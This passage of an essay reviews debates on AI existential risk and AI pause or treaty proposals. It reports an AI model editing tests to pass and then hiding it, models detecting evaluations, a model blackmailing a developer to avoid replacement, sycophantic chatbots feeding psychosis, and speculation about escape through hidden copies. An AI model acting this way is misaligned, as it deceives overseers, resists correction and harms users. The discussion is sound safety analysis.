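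Like Carlsmith, Soares compares training with evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat fairly healthily, because the sweetest thing they were likely to find was honeycomb. Liking sweet things was always different from eating well, but the difference mattered little until people were clever enough to invent foods like Oreos. Birth control similarly let people have sex without reproducing. Soares expects a much cleverer AI to invent options that its training never contained, and to prefer some of them to being helpful.

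Soares thinks gradient descent makes this likely because a network has to start working while it is still stupid. Training strengthens crude tendencies that help early on, then builds on them, and they are hard to remove later. His main example was a chatbot inventing court cases for a legal brief. A model trained to predict text tends to produce whatever most resembles a real brief, and a made-up case fits that pattern better than "I don't know" does. Telling the model to play a lawyer who admits ignorance doesn't help, since that lawyer would never have written the brief. Soares called this explanation the most obvious guess and admitted that nobody could look inside the model to confirm it.

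Soares was sure that developers would eventually remove the habit, but he said that retraining a network usually replaces one set of odd drives with another. If developers can remove the habit without introducing new odd drives, such drives are less ingrained than he suggests.

Soares argued that almost any aim is easier to achieve with more computers and more energy, so a capable AI that doesn't care about people would keep building until it had left them nowhere to live. He called this use of instrumental convergence central to his case. He said runaway self-improvement was "not central at all". It is one reason things might move fast, but a tangled network might understand itself no better than its makers do. His case also doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving on a particular day. He worries about the automation of the abilities that took humans from the savannah to chip factories,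 such as doing science and building infrastructure, whether that takes a month or many years.

Soares didn't know when this would happen, and found both two years and twelve plausible. He gave higher odds than Yudkowsky did to language models falling short and the field needing another insight. Greenberg was puzzled that a system could be superhuman at hundreds of tasks and still fail at things a 14-year-old can do. Soares guessed that the models relied on shallow thinking and an enormous amount of practice, and said they still couldn't do the harder kinds of mathematics. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so that example is out of date. This makes the plateau Soares hoped for look less likely, but it isn't evidence about what goals such systems would have.

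### Whether good behaviour is evidence

Greenberg's strongest challenge was that developers had gained a great deal of control between GPT-3 and GPT-5. He asked twice why the trend shouldn't continue if each model behaves better than the last, and the second time Soares gave his best argument of the episode. Suppose someone watching early humans has two theories. One is that humans care about having descendants. The other is that they care about food and sex, and will invent birth control as soon as they can. Both theories predict that cleverer early humans will have more children, so seeing this happen doesn't show which is true. Similarly, you would see a helpful chatbot whether it shares our aims or has proxy drives that happen to overlap with them in training.

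Some made-up numbers show how far this reply goes. Start with even odds between the two theories, and suppose that good behaviour is 95% likely if the AI shares our aims and 90% likely if it has proxy drives. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that it shares our aims:

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51

| Observation | Chance if the AI shares our aims | Chance if it has proxy drives | Resulting belief that it shares our aims |
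|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in ordinary use | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Then one odd case | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| The odd case, if both theories predict it equally | 30% | 30% | 51% |

Soares is right that ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence and that a single odd case can be strong evidence. But he went too far in calling good behaviour "not evidence either way", because small differences add up. Twenty independent tests with the same 95% and 90% would raise the belief from 50% to 75%. A million similar chats don't count as a million independent tests, so developers need to try their models in unfamiliar situations.

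The last row of the table comes from another of Greenberg's objections. Soares's favourite odd case was the chatbot that feeds a user's psychosis. Such a chatbot will say, when asked in the abstract, that a person with symptoms of psychosis should get some sleep, but in a long conversation it may tell the same person that they are the chosen one. Greenberg pointed out that the chatbot may be doing what it was asked to do, earning good ratings from users. A model that had perfectly learned its makers' target would then flatter people too. Soares granted that the line was blurry. The raters may not have included anyone vulnerable to psychosis, in which case the training data would not have shown the difference between helping users and flattering them.

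If Greenberg is right, the case isn't evidence either way on whether training leaves unintended drives in a network. It still isn't reassuring, because a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen target is also misaligned.

### Critics of the evolution analogy

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks Soares's theory of proxy drives shouldn't rely so heavily on human evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope points out that evolution selects genes but doesn't train brains, which each learn for themselves. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Evolution also can't intervene when someone is about to use a condom, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the connections that produce a network's behaviour. Pope adds that modern people are new training runs on different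 data, rather than ancient people moved to a new environment, so their behaviour doesn't show what happens when a trained system meets something new.

Pope's argument works well for habits people learn during their lives, but less well for the taste for sugar, which is largely inborn and has changed little since our ancestors lived on the savannah.

*IABIED Book Review* (2026), a survey of the debate named after the initials of the book's title, defends the analogy with evolution by noting that chatbot training also has two layers. People's ratings train a model of what people like, which then trains the chatbot. The review also describes an experiment showing, without relying on the analogy, that gradient descent can produce proxy drives. In 2022, researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game called CoinRun, and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved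 the coin, the AI usually ran to the end anyway. Placing the coin at random during training easily fixed this by teaching the AI to go for the coin, but the researchers already knew what problem to look for.

The philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues that developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI in a wide range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can also partly inspect its workings and train against any general desire for power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that some faults will appear only after an AI has done a lot more thinking or has built other AIs. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, which the history of human diets doesn't provide.

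Pope and Nora Belrose went further in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. They argued that human values are easy for an AI to learn because they appear throughout everything people write, and can't be very complicated if nearly everyone shares them. They put the risk of extinction at about 1%, according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), whose author is much more pessimistic. After skimming the essay, Soares (2023) replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* with Leahy's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it. He also compared well-behaved AIs to squirrels, arguing that because nobody expects squirrels to invent birth control, their failure to do so isn't evidence of what much cleverer squirrels would do.

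Pope complained in the comments that Soares had missed the argument. Pope and Belrose had claimed that values are easy to connect to an AI's decisions as well as easy to know, so training would produce an aligned AI before one able to destroy civilisation. Soares expects the opposite, that research into how networks think will show people how to make them more capable before it shows how to align them. The disagreement depends on whether models' motives improve as fast as their abilities, and only experiments, not analogies, can show that.

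Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a different objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They argue that the odd cases show human drives, not alien ones. When Elon Musk's company tried to make its chatbot Grok less "woke", for example, Grok began calling itself MechaHitler, a name based on a human dictator. The objection to the word "alien" is fair. A machine with human vices and superhuman abilities could still do enormous harm, but it would probably want some things that involve people, which makes it harder to be sure that people would have no place in its plans.

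### Tests, cheating and the off switch

One listener asked why anyone should take AI risk seriously when climate scientists have data and models, while people who worry about AI have "hand-wavy theoretical arguments". Soares replied that some problems can't be tested neatly. A country might test whether a man would make a benevolent dictator by letting him run a small village for a week under observation, but a would-be tyrant would behave perfectly for a week if it got him the army. Soares conceded that he had no meaningful statistics, and said the burden of proof should fall on whoever builds the machine.

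The village analogy gives good reason not to trust the man, but little reason to be nearly certain that he is a tyrant. Soares is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. He can reasonably ask developers to show that their systems are safe, but he also needs to support his own forecast.

In 2025, Soares recalled that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, when asked for a program that would pass a set of tests, sometimes edited the tests to make them easier. If a user objected, the model apologised, then edited the tests again and hid it better. Soares took the hiding to show that the model knew, in some sense, that the user didn't want this. The behaviour is a good example of a proxy drive, since passing tests and writing working code usually go together in training. It is far from deceptive alignment, which requires patience, because the model went back to editing the tests right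 after apologising.

Soares also said that models can already detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes write in their reasoning that they should answer accordingly. In terms of the worked example, an AI that detects the test and has something to hide is as likely to pass as an honest one, so passing doesn't change the odds.

Soares said that people mostly can't unplug a dangerous AI, whereas Leahy had said that they wouldn't want to. Someone threatened by a chatbot, for example, has no access to its plug. Soares thought the world would be safer if governments installed off switches in every data centre and monitored for danger, but nobody had done this. He added that a real superintelligence would give no sign of trouble until it was too late, and by then would be running smaller copies of itself on computers that nobody knew could run an AI.

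This assumes that the first AI to want to escape will also be good enough at hiding it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks weaker systems will give people plenty of practice first. Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, praises the book's chapter on evolution and recommends the book to general readers but rejects its thesis. He largely accepts that a superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would be fatal. But superintelligence may arrive decades from now, after researchers have spent years watching powerful AIs do harmful things nobody intended, a possibility he says the book hardly discusses. Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, also complains of premises the book doesn't fully explain.

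Soares argues that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to stronger ones, and that humanity gets no second try. First theories are usually a little wrong. Even Newton's mechanics, after centuries of successful tests, failed at very high energies. MIRI's research made him more pessimistic. He and his colleagues looked for a simple mathematical model of an AI that would let people change its goals if they got them wrong the first time, and they found a flaw in every proposed solution. This suggests that there is no easy general recipe for corrigibility. It doesn't show that trained systems will resist correction, and developers retrain theirs all the time.

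### Why an AI would not stop at "enough"

Greenberg asked Soares, as he had asked Leahy, why an AI would remake the whole world when people often decide they have enough. It might instead wander off to pursue its own interests, like the AIs at the end of the film *Her*. Soares said that people who have had enough of their careers turn to something else they want, such as time with their families, rather than lying down in a dark room. He also thought that most people are modest because they have little power, and that even a lazy man would have wishes if offered a genie. Like Leahy, he thought developers had no reason to build a lazy AI, and he said they soon retrain chatbots that avoid work.

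Soares's genie example is a good reply to Greenberg, but one of the wishes Soares mentioned was world peace. Power does make people more ambitious, but whether their ambition leaves room for anyone else depends on what they care about.

Greenberg asked whether efforts to make AIs behave well would at least leave them caring about us a little. Soares thought a little care might be worse than none. Humans cared somewhat about wolves, and bred them into dogs because dogs suited people better. People also care about nature, but many would, given the power, do something about parasites that eat their way out of living animals. An AI with some interest in "kind of human-like things" might similarly redesign us, with results he called "mostly horror stories".

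The alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws a more hopeful lesson from breeding, which he thinks resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does. Breeders choose the traits they want, as developers try to do. If humans had been carefully bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he would expect them to be friendly, at least up to roughly the present range of human ability.

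Wolves still exist, which is also awkward for Soares's example. Transformer's *Book Review* (2025) objects that he and Yudkowsky never properly explain why humans keep monkeys around, when getting rid of them might serve human aims better. An AI that cared about people even slightly might leave some of them alive, since it would give up very little by doing so. Humanity would still have lost control of its future, which is an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, but not everyone would be dead. For similar reasons, Shlegeris doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone while taking over. He thinks an AI barely strong enough to win might be more lethal than a far stronger one, because it might have to kill people to achieve its goals even if it would rather not.

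## Proposals to pause or limit AI, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, most of Greenberg's guests who discussed existential risk from AI proposed a way to address it. Nearly all the proposals rely on controlling the computer chips that developers use to train AI.

### A pause until AI is safe

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the largest AI systems for six months. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI later that year. In the Clearer Thinking episode *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he called for a pause lasting until developers could build "provably safe" AI, meaning AI with a mathematical guarantee that it won't escape human control or help anyone make biological or cyber weapons. Under his proposal,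 people could still use existing models and train smaller ones.

Greenberg asked how such a guarantee could cover a system that finds security flaws in software. Both programmers who repair flaws and thieves who exploit them need that ability, and the system can't determine whose code it is reading. Two years later another guest, Malo Bourgon, told Greenberg that Anthropic's Mythos model seemed at least as good as most of the world's experts at finding and exploiting such flaws. Meindertsma admitted that he wasn't convinced anyone could build a provably safe system and didn't know exactly how to define one. He did think existing models had already proved unsafe, because users had bypassed the safeguards of practically all of them. Greenberg replied that a flashlight isn't provably safe either, since you can kill someone with it, so the standard has to specify how much danger is too much.

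Greenberg also thought developers would complain that they had no idea when they could start again. Meindertsma answered that people can reverse a pause whenever they like, but can't reverse the creation of a superhuman intelligence. This is a good reason to stop too early rather than too late. But if nobody can meet the condition for restarting, the pause is permanent in practice. Meindertsma also suggested a weaker condition, that a system can't escape human control. This condition is easier to defend because it leaves out misuse.

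He thought developers should stop in April 2024, because he believed the next training run had more than a 1% chance of producing a dangerous system. Developers have since trained many more capable models without a catastrophe, but this is little evidence against his estimate. If each run carried a 1% risk, there would be about an 82% chance of completing twenty runs safely.

Meindertsma didn't think tests before release were enough, because thieves can steal a model, users can give it new tools, and things can go wrong inside the laboratory. Greenberg described the developers' view that they reach safety step by step, by releasing a model, finding its faults and fixing them in the next. He said this works if abilities grow smoothly, but they jumped between GPT-2, which could write cute stories, and GPT-4, two models later, which was more like an intern. Meindertsma added that training costs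 so much that each new model has to be a big step.

A familiar objection is that careful developers will stop and careless ones will carry on. Meindertsma, like almost every later guest, answered that a government can track the specialised chips used to train leading models, whereas anyone can copy a program or an idea unnoticed. Training a leading model takes months in a data centre full of these chips, and only a few firms supply them, so a government can follow the chips from those firms to their buyers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that TSMC uses.

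Kat Woods, who runs the AI safety charity Nonlinear, argued in Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024) that societies slow technologies down all the time. Scientists could clone humans but don't, few countries have nuclear weapons, and armies have rarely used biological ones. She argued that even an imperfect pause would be useful, because if the leading countries don't build a dangerous AI, weaker ones will have nothing to copy. North Korea built its bomb by copying what others had invented, and Woods thinks it could never have invented one itself.

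Greenberg asked whether developers would simply move to a country that hadn't paused. Woods expected some would, but thought countries that paused would press others to join them. Britain did this with abolition after ending slavery itself, partly on principle and partly because it didn't want rivals to keep an advantage it had given up. She added that each side in the race says it would rather slow down but can't because of the others. Greenberg wondered whether they really want to stop or only don't want to be overtaken.

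Woods's examples differ in how much there is to gain by cheating. Cloning a child gives a government no advantage, so the taboo is easy to keep. Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI, and their history is less encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them, which had no provision for inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme.

### Autonomy, liability and competition

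Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes safety from control. In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), he noted that parents keep their children safe without being under their control, while an employee may disagree with the boss about everything and still follow orders. Aguirre thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, even one willing to be controlled, partly because of its speed. If it thinks a thousand times faster than you do, a minute spent answering its question is like nearly seventeen hours to it, so it will soon start deciding for itself.

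Greenberg described an already possible case in which you connect a language model to your email and bank account, tell it to make money, and go to bed. By morning it may have done 20,000 things, and you would have trouble even finding out whether you approve of them. Aguirre said that control requires human input, and autonomy means acting without it.

He would therefore discourage developers from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence in one system. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is brilliant but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. His rules follow from this:

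1. A cap on the computation that developers may use to train and run a model, as a firm barrier to superintelligence.
2. Safety standards, including controllability, that become stricter as systems become more powerful.
3. Strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so that the company pays for any harm even if it wasn't careless.
4. Safe harbours, meaning milder liability, for systems that lack at least one of the three.

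Liability gives a company good reason to avoid harms it could pay for. It is a much weaker deterrent against extinction, after which nobody could sue, or any disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so Aguirre also needs the cap. It has become harder to win support for the safe harbours since he proposed them, because the leading companies now sell agents that are general, capable and increasingly autonomous. The podcast directory radio.at lists an episode from October 6, 2026, in which Greenberg and the journalist Garrison Lovely discuss a similar distinction between machines built to replace all human labour and AI built for particular valuable problems.

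Greenberg asked whether cleverer models might be easier to control, since they are better at anticipating what people value. Aguirre, like Leahy, distinguished knowing what people value from caring about it. He cited a test in which an Anthropic model learned that its developers planned to replace it and tried to blackmail one of them. Earlier models weren't clever enough to think of that. He acknowledged that models' ethics seemed to be getting more coherent, which gave him some hope that they would behave well, but not that people could control them.

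In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), the entrepreneur Kristian Rönn explained why companies don't choose safer products on their own. A "Darwinian demon" is a selection pressure that rewards behaviour harmful to others. Predators that evolve to hunt too well may eat all their prey and then starve, because natural selection favours traits that help now, even if they cause harm later. Similarly, an AI company that pauses loses investors and researchers to its rivals. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, Microsoft offered to employ him and his staff, and the board reinstated him. Greenberg checked that the comparison with evolution was more than a metaphor. Evolution needs copying, variation and selection, and companies do copy each other's strategies, alter them and go out of business.

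Rönn would like chips that block the training of a model until its developer has shown it to be safe. When Greenberg asked what the chip would check, Rönn admitted that nobody can tell in advance what a large network will do, so the idea wasn't realistic yet. His company, Lucid Computing, works on the easier problem of showing where chips are, which gives him a commercial interest in rules that require location tracking. He would begin with export controls, under which the United States sells chips to a data centre in the Gulf only if it can track them. But China, cut off from the best American chips, is building its own supply chain, and such controls become less effective as that supply chain develops.

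Gabriel Alfour, who founded Conjecture with Leahy, blames political institutions that have hardly changed in 250 years. In Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), he imagined a way of building nuclear bombs for under a thousand dollars. He said a civilisation with good institutions would be delighted and use them for engineering, but ours would be terrified. Greenberg doubted that Americans could now write a better constitution than the one they have. Alfour would accept a treaty that let AI develop in small steps, with agents taking on longer tasks only once they had proved safe on shorter ones. When Greenberg said that companies already work in steps, Alfour replied that they aim to automate AI research, after which development will continue without waiting for people.

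### A ban on superintelligence

On Clearer Thinking in October 2025, Soares called for a global ban on superintelligence research and development. He argued that most consumers would hardly notice, because they could keep using today's chatbots. Inspectors would monitor chips and data centres, whose owners could run existing models but not train new ones. Data centres are hard to hide because they draw as much electricity as a small city. Soares thought inspections would be easy in 2025 and perhaps still easy a year later. He expected them to get harder after that, because a human runs on about 100 watts, so intelligence clearly doesn't need a city's worth of power.

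Greenberg asked what to do if one country refused to take part and attracted all the companies. Soares said other states should try diplomacy first, then sabotage. He cited as precedents the Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025. He would even welcome states sabotaging each other's leading AI projects without any treaty, because it would give people more time.

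Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, and Aguirre had told Greenberg in July that this was one of the scenarios that kept him up at night. Accepting that danger may be reasonable for someone who, like Soares, is nearly certain that superintelligence means extinction, but someone who puts the risk at 10% has much less reason to accept it.

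Greenberg suggested a joint "Manhattan Project", in which the AI companies would stop competing and work together slowly and carefully. Meindertsma had liked a similar plan from the campaign group ControlAI, because he would rather give the power to a democratic body than to OpenAI. Soares said a joint project "still kills us", because nobody would get a second try. His reply assumes that the project would go all the way to superintelligence. If the companies used the lack of competition to stop earlier, they would achieve much of what he wants from a ban.

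When Greenberg mentioned people who hope that superintelligence could solve global poverty and the climate crisis, Soares said it was a mistake to think people must either race ahead now or never have the benefits. He said they should first learn how to give AI the right goals, but he doesn't expect today's researchers to manage this soon. He compared them to alchemists in the year 1100, who were right that lead can become gold but had no idea how to do it. He hopes that people will find ways to make humans more intelligent, and that these smarter humans will solve the problem, perhaps within thirty years.

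### An agreement between the United States and China

Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, presented the most detailed plan in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). MIRI has drafted a treaty that begins with the United States and China, who would then bring in their allies. They would put AI chips into data centres that both sides monitor, ban some kinds of research, and limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

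| Operations in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |

Developers already train models above the upper limit, but Bourgon wanted it that low to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms. Owners would also have to register any group of linked chips equivalent to 16 or more of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so fifteen of them, just under the registration limit, do about 6 × 10¹⁵. They would take 19 days to reach the monitored range and more than five years to reach the banned one. Anyone trying to evade the limits would therefore have to hide a much larger cluster or join many small ones.

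Greenberg asked how easily a country could cheat or acquire chips in secret. Bourgon said inspectors could start with simple methods borrowed from arms control, including "challenge inspections", in which one side demands to see a site it suspects. Later, the chips could report their location, detect forbidden kinds of training, and stop working unless someone renewed their licence every month or so. Most of the technology exists, but engineers still have to make it hard to tamper with. One idea is a casing that destroys the chip if anybody opens it.

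Greenberg also doubted that the politics would work, since President Trump seemed to oppose regulating AI. Bourgon replied that Ronald Reagan became depressed after watching *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and later negotiated with Gorbachev. Greenberg agreed that Trump might well act if he believed in the danger and could take credit for averting it.

Aguirre had made a related argument, that an agreement becomes possible once both governments decide, for selfish reasons, that nobody could control such a system. Some invented numbers show why belief matters so much. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at −100 and a catastrophe at −1,000, whoever causes it, and that the chance of catastrophe is *p*. If its rival has stopped, racing on alone is worth

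100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*

which is more than zero only if *p* is below about 9%. Above that, both governments would rather stop. But if the rival is secretly racing, the government that stops faces the same danger and also loses the race. Each will therefore stop only if it can check on the other, so a treaty needs inspections even between governments that are equally frightened.

Bourgon would begin with a smaller agreement not to make models with dangerous abilities publicly downloadable. Compliance is easy to verify because everyone can see what a company has published. Greenberg liked the idea of starting with early wins, but Bourgon doubted there were ten or twenty years to build on them.

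### Whether limits on computing power would hold

Bourgon conceded that better algorithms would eventually make the treaty ineffective. He said someone with a few brilliant ideas might one day train a dangerous system on four desktop computers. He called the treaty a stopgap and hoped it would work for ten or twenty years.

Even that may be optimistic, because Bourgon himself said that developers can train an equally capable model with far less computation two years later. Woods had suggested limiting developers to the amount of computation ChatGPT had needed, and expected this to keep AI close to its 2024 level. If Bourgon is right, developers could soon use the same amount to train models well beyond that level. Aguirre also expected algorithms to improve, but found it hard to imagine arbitrarily powerful systems that didn't need much more computation.

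Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, the model would fit under the limit in less than seven years. The limit would last ten years only if algorithms became no more than about 1.6 times as efficient each year, and twenty years only if they became no more than about 1.26 times as efficient each year.

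A ban on some research is meant to slow algorithmic progress, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect new ideas. Bourgon pointed out that some ideas are theoretical or need very little computation to test. Limiting computation would still slow algorithmic progress, because many other ideas need large experiments. So a cap on computation could well work for several years, but probably not for twenty.

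### The case against a pause

A person can believe the danger is real and still oppose a pause. Developers learn how AI fails by building and testing it, and a pause would leave safety researchers with older models to study. A weakly enforced pause would stop the most careful developers first, while strict enforcement would require powerful inspectors, and both Rönn and Bourgon worry about a police state. Restrictions can also remain after the reasons for them are gone. Greenberg cited nuclear power as a technology that governments had slowed drastically, and Bourgon agreed but called the slowdown a tragedy.

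David Dalrymple, who had worked on the kind of mathematical guarantees for AI that Meindertsma wanted, argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) that global coordination on using AI safely was no longer plausible. He now puts more hope in well-disposed AIs cooperating to defend against bad ones, and his estimate of the chance of doom has fallen to 5%.

Delaying AI would also lead to more deaths, as Hoffman had told Greenberg. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, a ten-year pause would result in 300 million more deaths, equal to nearly 4% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, such a pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about four percentage points. Bourgon's estimate of the chance of disaster varies between 25% and 75% depending on the day, and even at 25%,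 the pause would need to remove only about a sixth of the risk. On Dalrymple's estimate, it would need to remove about three-quarters. Anyone who also counts future generations, as Carlsmith does, would accept a pause that reduced the risk by far less.
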